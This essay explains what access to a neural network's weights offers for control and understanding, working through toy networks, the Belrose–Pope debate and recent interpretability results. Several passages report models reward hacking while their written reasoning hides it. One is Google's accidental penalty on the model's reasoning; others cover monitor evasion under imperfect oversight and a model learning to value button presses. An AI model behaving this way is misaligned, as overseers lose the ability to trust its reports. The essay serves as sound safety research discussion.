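# Access to a neural network's weights and understanding of what it computes

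## What having every weight means

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding many numbers. A training procedure sets most of those numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them until the outputs score well on a set of examples. The network behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, which takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The developer has every number in the model and can change any of them, but usually cannot explain how the model arrives at a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

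People who study the risks of AI disagree about what access to all of a model's weights makes possible. Some think it is enough to keep AI under control, some think it will soon bring understanding, and others think models remain opaque despite it. Judging between these views requires knowing what weights are, and a network with nine weights is enough to start.

### A network small enough to read

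A neural network is made of units. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a unit's computation in two steps. The unit first multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. It then passes this sum, z, through a simple function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Weights and biases, usually both called "weights" or "parameters", stay fixed after training. Activations exist only while the network processes an input, and each new input produces new ones.

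Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can take two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit with inputs x1 and x2 outputs 1 whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. For it to output 1 when only one input is 1, w1 + b and w2 + b must both be positive, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is positive too. For it to output 0 when both inputs are 0, b must be zero or less. Subtracting b from the sum therefore leaves w1 + w2 + b positive, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

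Two "hidden" units between input and output solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin take the following network from an older textbook (their output passes through a further ReLU, which makes no difference here):

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

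A person can say what each part of this network is for. The first hidden unit counts the ones. The second stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, and subtracting it twice cancels the first unit's count of two. The middle rows have identical activations, so the hidden layer preserves only how many inputs were on, not which ones, and that is all the task needs. It helps that the network has so few numbers, that anyone can check every possible input, and that each unit happens to match an idea English already has a word for.

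Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover a network's computation from its weights and activations. In this field, a feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that interfering with the feature change the behaviour connected with that concept. The unit h2 meets both requirements, because it is positive exactly when both inputs are 1, and forcing it to zero makes the network output 2 in that case. A circuit is a set of features or units that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. Here the whole network is one circuit. In large models, single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore speak of superposition, in which a network has more features than units and the features overlap, and they train second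 networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the features.

Jurafsky and Martin stipulate the weights of this example, but real networks get theirs from training, which uses gradients. If the last weight were −1.5 instead of −2, then with both inputs at 1 the output would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. Here the rate for the last weight is 2 × 0.5 × h2 = 1, so the weight should go down. Lowering it by half that rate brings it to −2, where the error is zero. On the other three inputs h2 is 0, so the change doesn't affect the output. (An actual training run adjusts all the weights together, in far smaller steps and over many examples.) This arithmetic doesn't use the fact that h2 means "both", so it would work just as well in a network where nobody knew what any unit meant.

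### The same function in other numbers

The small network is easy to disguise. List the hidden units in the opposite order and only the labels change. Or triple the weights into h1, making it max(0, 3·x1 + 3·x2), and divide its output weight by three: when both inputs are 1 the unit now reaches 6, a third of which is 2, as before. Do both, and treat h2 likewise with a factor of five (its bias has to grow too), and the result is

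k1 = max(0, 5·x1 + 5·x2 − 5)

k2 = max(0, 3·x1 + 3·x2)

output = k2/3 − 0.4·k1

which still answers "exactly one of the two" in all four cases.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains why both reordering and rescaling work. The next layer receives a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of n units therefore has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten units. Rescaling works because multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so there are also infinitely many rescaled versions. Reordering works whatever function the units apply, but this kind of rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter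 Symmetries* (2026) points out.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) states that it is unknown how often a network has equivalents beyond these two kinds. It also notes that networks trained on the same data from different random starts end up with very different weights yet compute similar functions, and that some of the difference in weights may come only from reordering the neurons.

So the weights determine the function, but different sets of weights can compute the same function, and a single number such as the 0.4 above has no meaning apart from the numbers around it. A shuffled network is no harder to understand in principle than an unshuffled one, because an analyst can work with any ordering. But reading the weights is different from understanding the function. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that an outsider can often recover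 a network's weights, up to order and scale, just by observing its outputs. They use "reverse-engineering" to mean recovering the full set of weights, which a developer already has.

### From nine numbers to 2.8 trillion

The small network has nine parameters, including those equal to zero: four weights into the hidden units, two into the output, and three biases. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on a public site for others to run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world by parameter count. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the count as 2.8 trillion. Reading one parameter every second, without sleep, would take a person nearly 89,000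 years.

Much of the arithmetic is nonetheless familiar. Most current language models are transformers, which are built from two kinds of component. Attention modules move information between positions in the text. The other components, as Barez and colleagues write them out, take weighted sums, apply a non-linear function and take weighted sums again, as the nine-number network does. According to *Kimi K3*, the model card for the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, all but one of that model's 93 layers contain 896 blocks of this second kind, called experts, each with 3,072 hidden units. Each of those layers therefore has about 2.75 million hidden units, compared with two in the nine-number network. The number of possible orderings of one expert's units has more than nine thousand digits.

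### Four things access might give

"Having the weights" can mean being able to run a model, to change it, to predict what it will do on new inputs, or to explain what it does. People arguing about access often switch between these meanings, even though someone can have some of these abilities without the others.

At the least, anyone with an open model's weights can run it, given enough hardware. At two bytes per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Changing a model requires only a score to improve and the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. Users of open models do this when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a task of their own.

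Prediction is harder than it looks. For one given input there is no difficulty: run the model and see. What a safety engineer would like to know is how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, and there are a lot of those. The table above covers every input the small network was meant for. Kimi K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000, and the number of possible inputs of that length has more than five million digits. Tests can only sample them, and agreement on a sample settles less than one might hope. Consider another small network:

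g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = g1 + g2

The second network, like the first, gives the right answer in all four cases. But when both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The test results alone aren't enough to predict this disagreement, but someone who knew that the first network adds its inputs and the second takes the difference between them could have predicted it without running either. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, noting that two may behave identically on a test while one relies on features that generalize and the other on a brittle shortcut.

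Explaining how a network works can therefore let researchers predict its behaviour, but it is less clear that it lets them control it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after finding a mechanism and confirming by experiment that it causes the behaviour, partly because other parts of a network can compensate when one is disabled. Control is also possible without explanation, as the repair of the −1.5 weight showed on a very small scale.

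### Goal, algorithm and implementation

"How does it work?" is several questions. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. The implementation level describes the physical or software form those steps take. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which explains why the total is the same in whatever order the cashier scans the shopping. This description doesn't specify whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, or whether it uses gears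 or a chip.

Under this scheme, the original small network and its disguised version have the same goal and algorithm but different implementations. The small network that takes differences has the same goal as those two on the four intended inputs but uses a different algorithm.

The developer of a large model has the complete bottom level, which is the weights. The top level looks secure too, since people write down the training objective, and Ku and colleagues show that it can yield real predictions. Without looking inside a model trained to predict text, we can expect it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where commonness ought not to matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Nobody wrote the middle level, the algorithms,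 because they come out of training.

At the top level, however, the training objective is the goal of the learning process, and it may not be the goal that best describes the trained network. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) brought Marr's levels to machine learning. In its analysis of a network that learns from rewards, the "algorithm" is the learning algorithm and the "implementation" includes the choice of architecture, so the whole analysis describes training. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies the levels to the finished model instead.

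The difference matters most for claims about what a model wants. At the computational level, "the model wants X" could mean that training rewarded X, or that X is a good summary of what the finished model's behaviour brings about. Even the nine-number network "wants" to detect a lone 1 in this weak sense, though nothing inside it represents an aim. At the algorithmic level, the phrase makes the stronger claim that some activations represent an outcome and that the computation selects outputs according to whether they lead to it. At the implementation level, it would mean that particular weights and activations hold that representation, so an engineer could locate and perhaps alter them. A model that aims to be helpful and a model that aims for approval might pass the same tests, much as the adding and subtracting networks do, and knowing the training objective would not be enough to distinguish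 them.

### Two meanings of "white box"

Engineers call a system a white box when its insides are open to them and a black box when they are not. "Open" can mean that someone can see and change everything inside, or that someone can explain why the system does what it does. Every neural network is a white box to its developer in the first sense, and the nine-number network is a white box in both senses.

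Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, encountered this ambiguity when he replied to an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who call AIs white boxes and human brains black boxes. In his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he asks everyone to drop both terms and offers two statements he hopes all sides can accept.

Whoever trains a language model can view any or all of its billions of weights and activations, and can perform gradient descent on the weights, adjusting them step by step to reduce the model's error. By contrast, even a mouse brain has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time, let alone run gradient descent on them.

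Byrnes also says that if a model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, and someone asks why it didn't output "banana", finding a satisfying intuitive answer might take decades of work. He contrasts this with ordinary engineering. If an airplane tends to pitch left in unusually thin air, its designers could work out why fairly quickly. Linux programmers could often explain an odd behaviour within minutes, and bugs that take years to track down are rare.

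Byrnes offers "decades" as a guess at how long it would take to find the algorithm that produced "apple", which is what the questioner wants. The developer can already give another kind of answer, that "apple" came out because the weighted sums favoured it, and can print every one of those sums. For a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its parameters on each token, the printout would be complete and correct, but it would describe the computation only at Marr's level of implementation.

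Byrnes doesn't think either statement is enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI, but he thinks each can be part of a larger argument. Pope and Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, disagree about how much one can conclude from the first statement.

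## The view that gradient access is enough for control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that anyone who can run gradient descent on a model has most of what they need to control it, even if they don't understand it. Belrose, an AI researcher, made the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. She and Pope developed it later that year in *AI is easy to control*, where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had recently won a $50,000 essay prize for disputing the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its values diverge from human ones.

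### Brains from outside, networks from inside

Belrose starts from the observation that people correct faults in complicated things by evaluating their behaviour, choosing a correction and intervening. Parents can do this only crudely, because nobody can record which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing or how strong each of the 100 trillion connections is. Brain scans pick up coarse traces of activity, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. So parents set an example, reward and punish, and children sometimes rebel by doing the opposite. Even so, most people turn out reasonably pro-social. Belrose infers that directly adjusting every connection in a neural network should achieve more than this outside influence does.

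Developers can use backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, to find the best direction in which to nudge all of a neural network's weights at once, on any criterion they specify. Someone who could run a model and edit its weights, but not compute gradients, would have to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the model to see how the criterion changed. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would take 2.8 trillion reruns per step. Backpropagation gets the same rates of change from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

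The argument's boldest claim is that training would tend to remove hidden motives. Belrose calls gradient descent "almost impossible to trick", because everything in the network that affects the output enters the calculation. Computation spent on a secret plan to kill the model's developers would not improve the score, so training would tend to put those weights to better use. Besides access, this claim assumes that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well.

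Belrose cites animal reward systems as a precedent. They directly change the connections in the brain by simple learning rules, which she counts as a crude white-box method. In humans, the reward system reliably produces empathy for friends, parental feeling and a desire for revenge, although its signals must be simple enough for the genome to encode. Byrnes doubts that this precedent helps. He says that a simple recipe for such drives may well exist but nobody knows what it is, and that the human ratings developers use to train chatbots reflect adults' preferences, which differ from innate drives.

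### The exchange between Soares and Pope

Soares skimmed *AI is easy to control* and published some quick objections. His objection about white boxes was that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what is going on inside it. He thought having the weights was a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. He also expected understanding to make models more capable before it made them safe.

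Pope replied that Soares had completely misunderstood his point, which was that white-box optimisation is better at controlling things than black-box optimisation, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works inside. He said this had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability.

Pope was right about what the argument claims. Belrose's earlier essay uses "white box" only to mean full read-write access. In a comment defending the term, Belrose said she wanted to replace the conventional view of networks as black boxes, and that running a gradient-based optimiser on a network costs essentially nothing.

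Soares had other objections that the clarification doesn't answer. He expected a capable AI to know what people want, but doubted that it would care. Its motives might match human wishes under the narrow conditions of training and diverge from them later, much as humans came to invent birth control. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes the related point that evolution had "white-box" access to human architecture too. Pope rejects the comparison with evolution. Natural selection keeps whichever variants do best, without computing a gradient, and he considers it much weaker, step for step, than gradient descent. He also argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and connect to its decisions, so an aligned system would arrive before one able to destroy civilisation.

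These claims are about which network will result from training. Access to the gradient isn't enough to determine whether they are true, as a single update illustrates.

### One gradient update

The developer of the model that reliably outputs "apple" might want it to output "banana" instead. On this prompt, the model gives "apple" a probability of 70%, "banana" 20%, and everything else, treated here as a single third option, 10%. It computes these probabilities by raising e to the power of each option's score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Each score is a weighted sum of activations. To keep the arithmetic short, this example follows one unit, which has an activation of 2 on this prompt and one weight into each of the three scores.

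The developer chooses a quantity to reduce, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. Here that is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It approaches zero as the probability of "banana" approaches 1.

This loss changes with each option's score at a rate equal to the option's probability minus its target, which is 1 for "banana" and 0 for the others. The rates are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying each by the activation of 2 gives the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding weight. The developer then subtracts a fraction of each weight's rate, here a tenth, from that weight and runs the model again.

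| Option | Probability before | Rate for the weight | Change to the weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 70% | 1.4 | −0.14 | 58.7% |
| banana | 20% | −1.6 | +0.16 | 30.6% |
| everything else | 10% | 0.2 | −0.02 | 10.7% |

Two more such steps make "banana" the most likely answer. In a real update, backpropagation also carries the rates back through earlier layers, so the weights that produced the activation of 2 change too. Like the repair of the −1.5 weight, these changes don't depend on what the unit stands for. The example illustrates Pope's point, since replacing "apple" took three steps, while Byrnes guessed that explaining it might take decades.

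But someone had to know that "banana" was the right answer. That was easy, but there is no formula for "be honest" or "write secure code", so developers fall back on human ratings or automatic tests. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks worries about the difference between outputs that look good to evaluators and outputs that evaluators want. A model that introduces subtle errors its overseers miss could score higher than an honest one, and the gradient would then point towards the errors.

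The developer also had to choose the prompt. The update was based on one prompt, but the network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the unit has an activation of 3 when a user asks what fruit supposedly fell near Isaac Newton. After the first step, the score for "apple" on that question is 0.42 lower and the score for "banana" is 0.48 higher, which cuts the odds of "apple" over "banana" by a factor of about 2.5. Developers train on many prompts together partly to prevent such damage, but they need some idea of what might go wrong to choose those prompts.

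Someone then has to check that the training had the intended result. The loss on the training prompts isn't enough for this, because it would be equally low whether the model had learned a narrow correction or a general tendency to favor bananas.

### When the gradient has nothing to choose between

The small networks that add and subtract their inputs are a precise example of this difficulty. Each has zero error on the four training cases, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it. Even a developer with access to every weight and gradient can't use gradient descent on these cases to turn one network into the other. Someone must first add a fifth case, such as both inputs at 0.5, and decide what the output should be.

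Marks agrees that white-box access is a real advantage, but he describes a version of this problem for motives. Suppose a model has learned that its human overseers have a thumbs-up button, and that during training they pressed it exactly when they were happy. The model might come to value their happiness or the button presses, and either goal would earn the same reward. Marks thinks the two goals are about equally simple for a model that knows enough about the world. If he is right, Belrose's appeal to simplicity doesn't show which one the model would learn.

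Belrose and Pope have a good reply, which is that developers can test for this. A developer could give the model a chance to press the button itself while the human is plainly unhappy, then restore the model to its saved state, change one detail and try again, which no psychologist can do with a person. If the model tries to press the button, the developer has found the missing training case and can run gradient descent on it. Byrnes objected that future AIs may keep learning while in use, so a test result could soon be out of date. Belrose answered that experimenters can include this too, by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens.

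The strength of the reply depends on which experiments are possible. Developers can test for an alternative goal only if someone has thought of it. Some situations are also too dangerous to create. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls contexts where going rogue could really succeed "dangerous inputs", and a developer can only imitate those. Soares expects a capable AI to find ways to tell the imitations from the real situations. Belrose and Pope have the stronger argument about the comparison with raising children, but an AI could be much easier to control than a child and still be unsafe in situations no child will ever face.

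### Google's accidental penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Belrose listed, among the advantages developers have over AIs, that developers can force an AI to explain itself in human language. An accident at Google was a test of what happens to such explanations when they count toward the score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the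 reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, the frequency of these terms stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The figures allow a rough calculation. If hacks themselves rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent ones went from about 11 to about 46, and those with some mention in the reasoning from about 89 to about 80. On that reckoning, most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about its hacks, and little of it from fewer hacks with any mention at all. (Google's 26% counts telltale features of solutions, so the true numbers may differ.)

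The training penalised certain text and reduced it, so in Belrose's terms nothing tricked the optimiser. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have called it a success, even though the behaviour got worse. The result is therefore evidence against using a visible quantity as a stand-in for the one that matters, but it doesn't show how well gradient descent would have done with an accurate measure of the hacks.

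The change in wording is also not evidence that the model meant to hide anything. Once mentioning hacking lowers the reward, training shifts the weights so that the model mentions it less, whether or not anything in the model represents an aim to conceal it. The penalty is a less certain cause of the rise in hacking than of the change in wording, because the ordinary reward for finishing tasks could have caused that rise.

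*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such results. An agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. If a violation brings extra reward g, the monitor catches it with probability p, and the penalty is c, then violating the rule raises the agent's expected reward whenever g is greater than p × c. With g at 1 and c at 10, this happens if the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. Training can improve the score by removing the violations or by making them harder to catch, so more training can make the agent less safe. How often training does the latter has to be measured. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less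 likely to cheat on complex tasks, which suggests that developers are having some success against this problem.

Some developers respond by not scoring the reasoning. A speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards only outcomes, because grading the reasoning risks teaching the model to trick the grader. Even then, the written reasoning may not reflect what the model does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models with a common penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. With that penalty, a model learned to reward hack while its written reasoning was about solving the problem.

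### Confirming the change

Google could count silent hacks because it had a second source of evidence, the solutions themselves. Belrose and Pope's method needs a similar source for every property a developer cares about, though a check from outside the network is often enough. But checking takes work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* says that monitoring agents by hand had so far been the only general strategy against reward hacking, and predicts that this will scale badly as agents' actions grow more complex.

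Interpretability adds nothing to the update itself, but it could help with the check. A researcher who knew that the unit in the "banana" example also responds to questions about Newton would know which prompt to test next. In Marks's example, it would help to learn whether the model's choices depend on a representation of the button or of the person's happiness, particularly for situations too dangerous to stage. This requires far less than a full explanation of the model, but the finding must be faithful to the computation that produces the behaviour. The developer would also have to be careful about adding the finding to the training score, because gradient descent might then change the interpretability reading without changing the motive.

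## The view that access will soon bring understanding

Some researchers expect they will soon be able to explain how large models compute their answers. One of their reasons is that a neural network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Another is that results from 2025 and 2026 suggest networks are more orderly inside than researchers had believed.

### Better conditions than neuroscience has

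A neuroscientist's instruments reach only some of an animal's neurons and add noise, and the brain has changed by the next trial. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes the smaller amount of information in biological recordings as the main bottleneck in applying the field's tools to biology. In an artificial network, the activation a researcher records is the same number the next layer uses, so there is no measurement error. A second run with the same input and the same order of arithmetic gives identical results, so any difference must come from something the experimenter changed. A researcher can also set a unit to zero, see how the output changes, and then fully restore the unit. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the experiment.

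A neural network can provide more data than any biological experiment could. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, compared neurons' responses with those to 10 billion tokens of text. An animal shown one stimulus per second would need more than 300 years to see that many stimuli.

However, people couldn't do the analysis by hand. The experts in Kimi K3 contain about 253 million hidden units. At ten minutes per unit, one person would need about 21,000 years of full-time work. This view therefore depends on AI systems to propose and test explanations, and Goodfire's researchers already use AI agents to do this.

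Exact records of single units don't help much if single units are the wrong thing to study. If superposition is common, each record shows a mixture of features, and researchers have to rely on a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. That second network only approximates the first.

### The cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, helped develop techniques for studying single neurons when he worked at OpenAI. He had long been pessimistic about understanding neural networks in detail, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of nearly 26,000 words that he calls a working hypothesis. Its main argument is that he and other researchers misread the evidence that had convinced them of superposition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam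 Altman, was among those who praised the essay, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*.

The most famous example of that evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had looked for something the two share. If the neuron represented sleekness, for instance, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory explanation, reports that such experiments found only cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both contain, according to *Media Monitor*. Ruling out sleekness doesn't rule out a V shape, since a neuron may respond to a simple pattern that people wouldn't think to test. But if any V shape were enough, the earlier experiments should have turned up other V-shaped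 things. The pattern may therefore be narrower than a plain V, and researchers could test this by showing the network drawings with the V altered or removed.

Another example came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

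He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into neurons for particular cars. If networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so most. This is stronger evidence than a new reading of one old neuron, because the two hypotheses predict different results. But it comes from image networks, and the essay's larger claim is about language models.

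### Neurons with one main job

Earlier attempts to interpret neurons in language models had little success. A 2023 Anthropic study scored explanations of a small model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

His essay gives a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In preliminary audits, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The ReLU units in the nine-number network are never negative, but in many newer models a neuron multiplies two quantities and its activation can be positive or negative, so each sign may have its own meaning. If 90% of poles have one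 job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job on each side, depending on how often both poles of a neuron are exceptions.

The estimate also depends on whether the auditors count weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if they count only strong activations and several related jobs if they include weak ones. Auditors must also decide whether nearly identical idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata says he included the number because early readers wanted a rough guide, and that why things share a neuron matters more.

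He answers that neurons branch as they learn, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network might count two unrelated jobs, but copies saved during training could show how one grew out of the other. This is a good use of access that neuroscientists don't have. It also makes it easier to claim that a neuron has one job, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. The claim is informative only if auditors decide which connections count before they look at the neuron.

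### Testing the descriptions

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Three weeks later, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), that answers part of this criticism. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its expert subnetworks.

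They first asked how many neurons matter at once. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, but there were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

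AI agents next wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is rarely about Colorado.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put simulated activations, based only on the description, in its place. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that they judged repairable.
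- An AI model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in the 10 billion tokens.

The text in the last result is new, so the result is hard to get by fitting an explanation to examples after the fact. All three results are best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

Some of a neuron's roles seem unrelated until researchers examine what it adds to the output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the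 cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

The sparsity result has held up less well as evidence that large models will be simple. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models without experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model needs about 12% of its active neurons.

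So a larger model uses its neurons more selectively, but an explanation of how it handles one token has more neurons to cover.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, *Media Monitor* reports. Hilton's figure covers everything that goes on inside a model, whereas Cammarata's, which is at least 9,000 times as large, is the share of neuron poles with a recognisable function.

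The hidden units in the nine-number network have accurate labels: h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 detects when both are. Changing the last weight from −2 to −1 leaves these labels correct, because nothing that feeds into h1 or h2 has changed. But when both inputs are 1, the output is now 2 − 1 = 1, so the network detects "at least one" instead of "exactly one". Someone who had a label for every hidden unit but didn't know the output weights couldn't tell which of the two tasks the network performs.

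In a large model, describing the connections between neurons is much harder than labelling the neurons. Goodfire's simulation test predicts a neuron's activation directly from a passage of text, so a description can do well without explaining how earlier layers produced the activation. The test also replaces only one neuron at a time, so it doesn't measure how losses combine. If explanations of a 60-layer model preserved 95% of what matters at each layer, and the losses multiplied, less than 5% would be left at the end. Real losses may not build up this way, but explanations of the parts can be good while the explanation of the whole model is poor.

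The gaps are also numerous. If a tenth of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on a token had no clear job, an explanation of that token would have more than 28,000 holes. (The 90% comes from a different model, so this gives only a sense of scale.)

A transformer's residual stream also needs explaining. It is a running total that each layer reads from and adds its own output to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, but still expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. So even if the neurons are readable, the residual stream that carries information between them could be harder to read.

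Cammarata accepts much of this. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, doesn't regard the finding as a full solution, and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Africa's (2026) summary of the essay, in *David Africa's Shortform*, describes the idea that readable neurons could be most of what interpretability needs as "highly speculative". Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. At most, the evidence suggests that researchers may be able to start with a model's own neurons and skip the second network. That would save work and remove a source of error, but they would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

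### Gao's case for complete understanding

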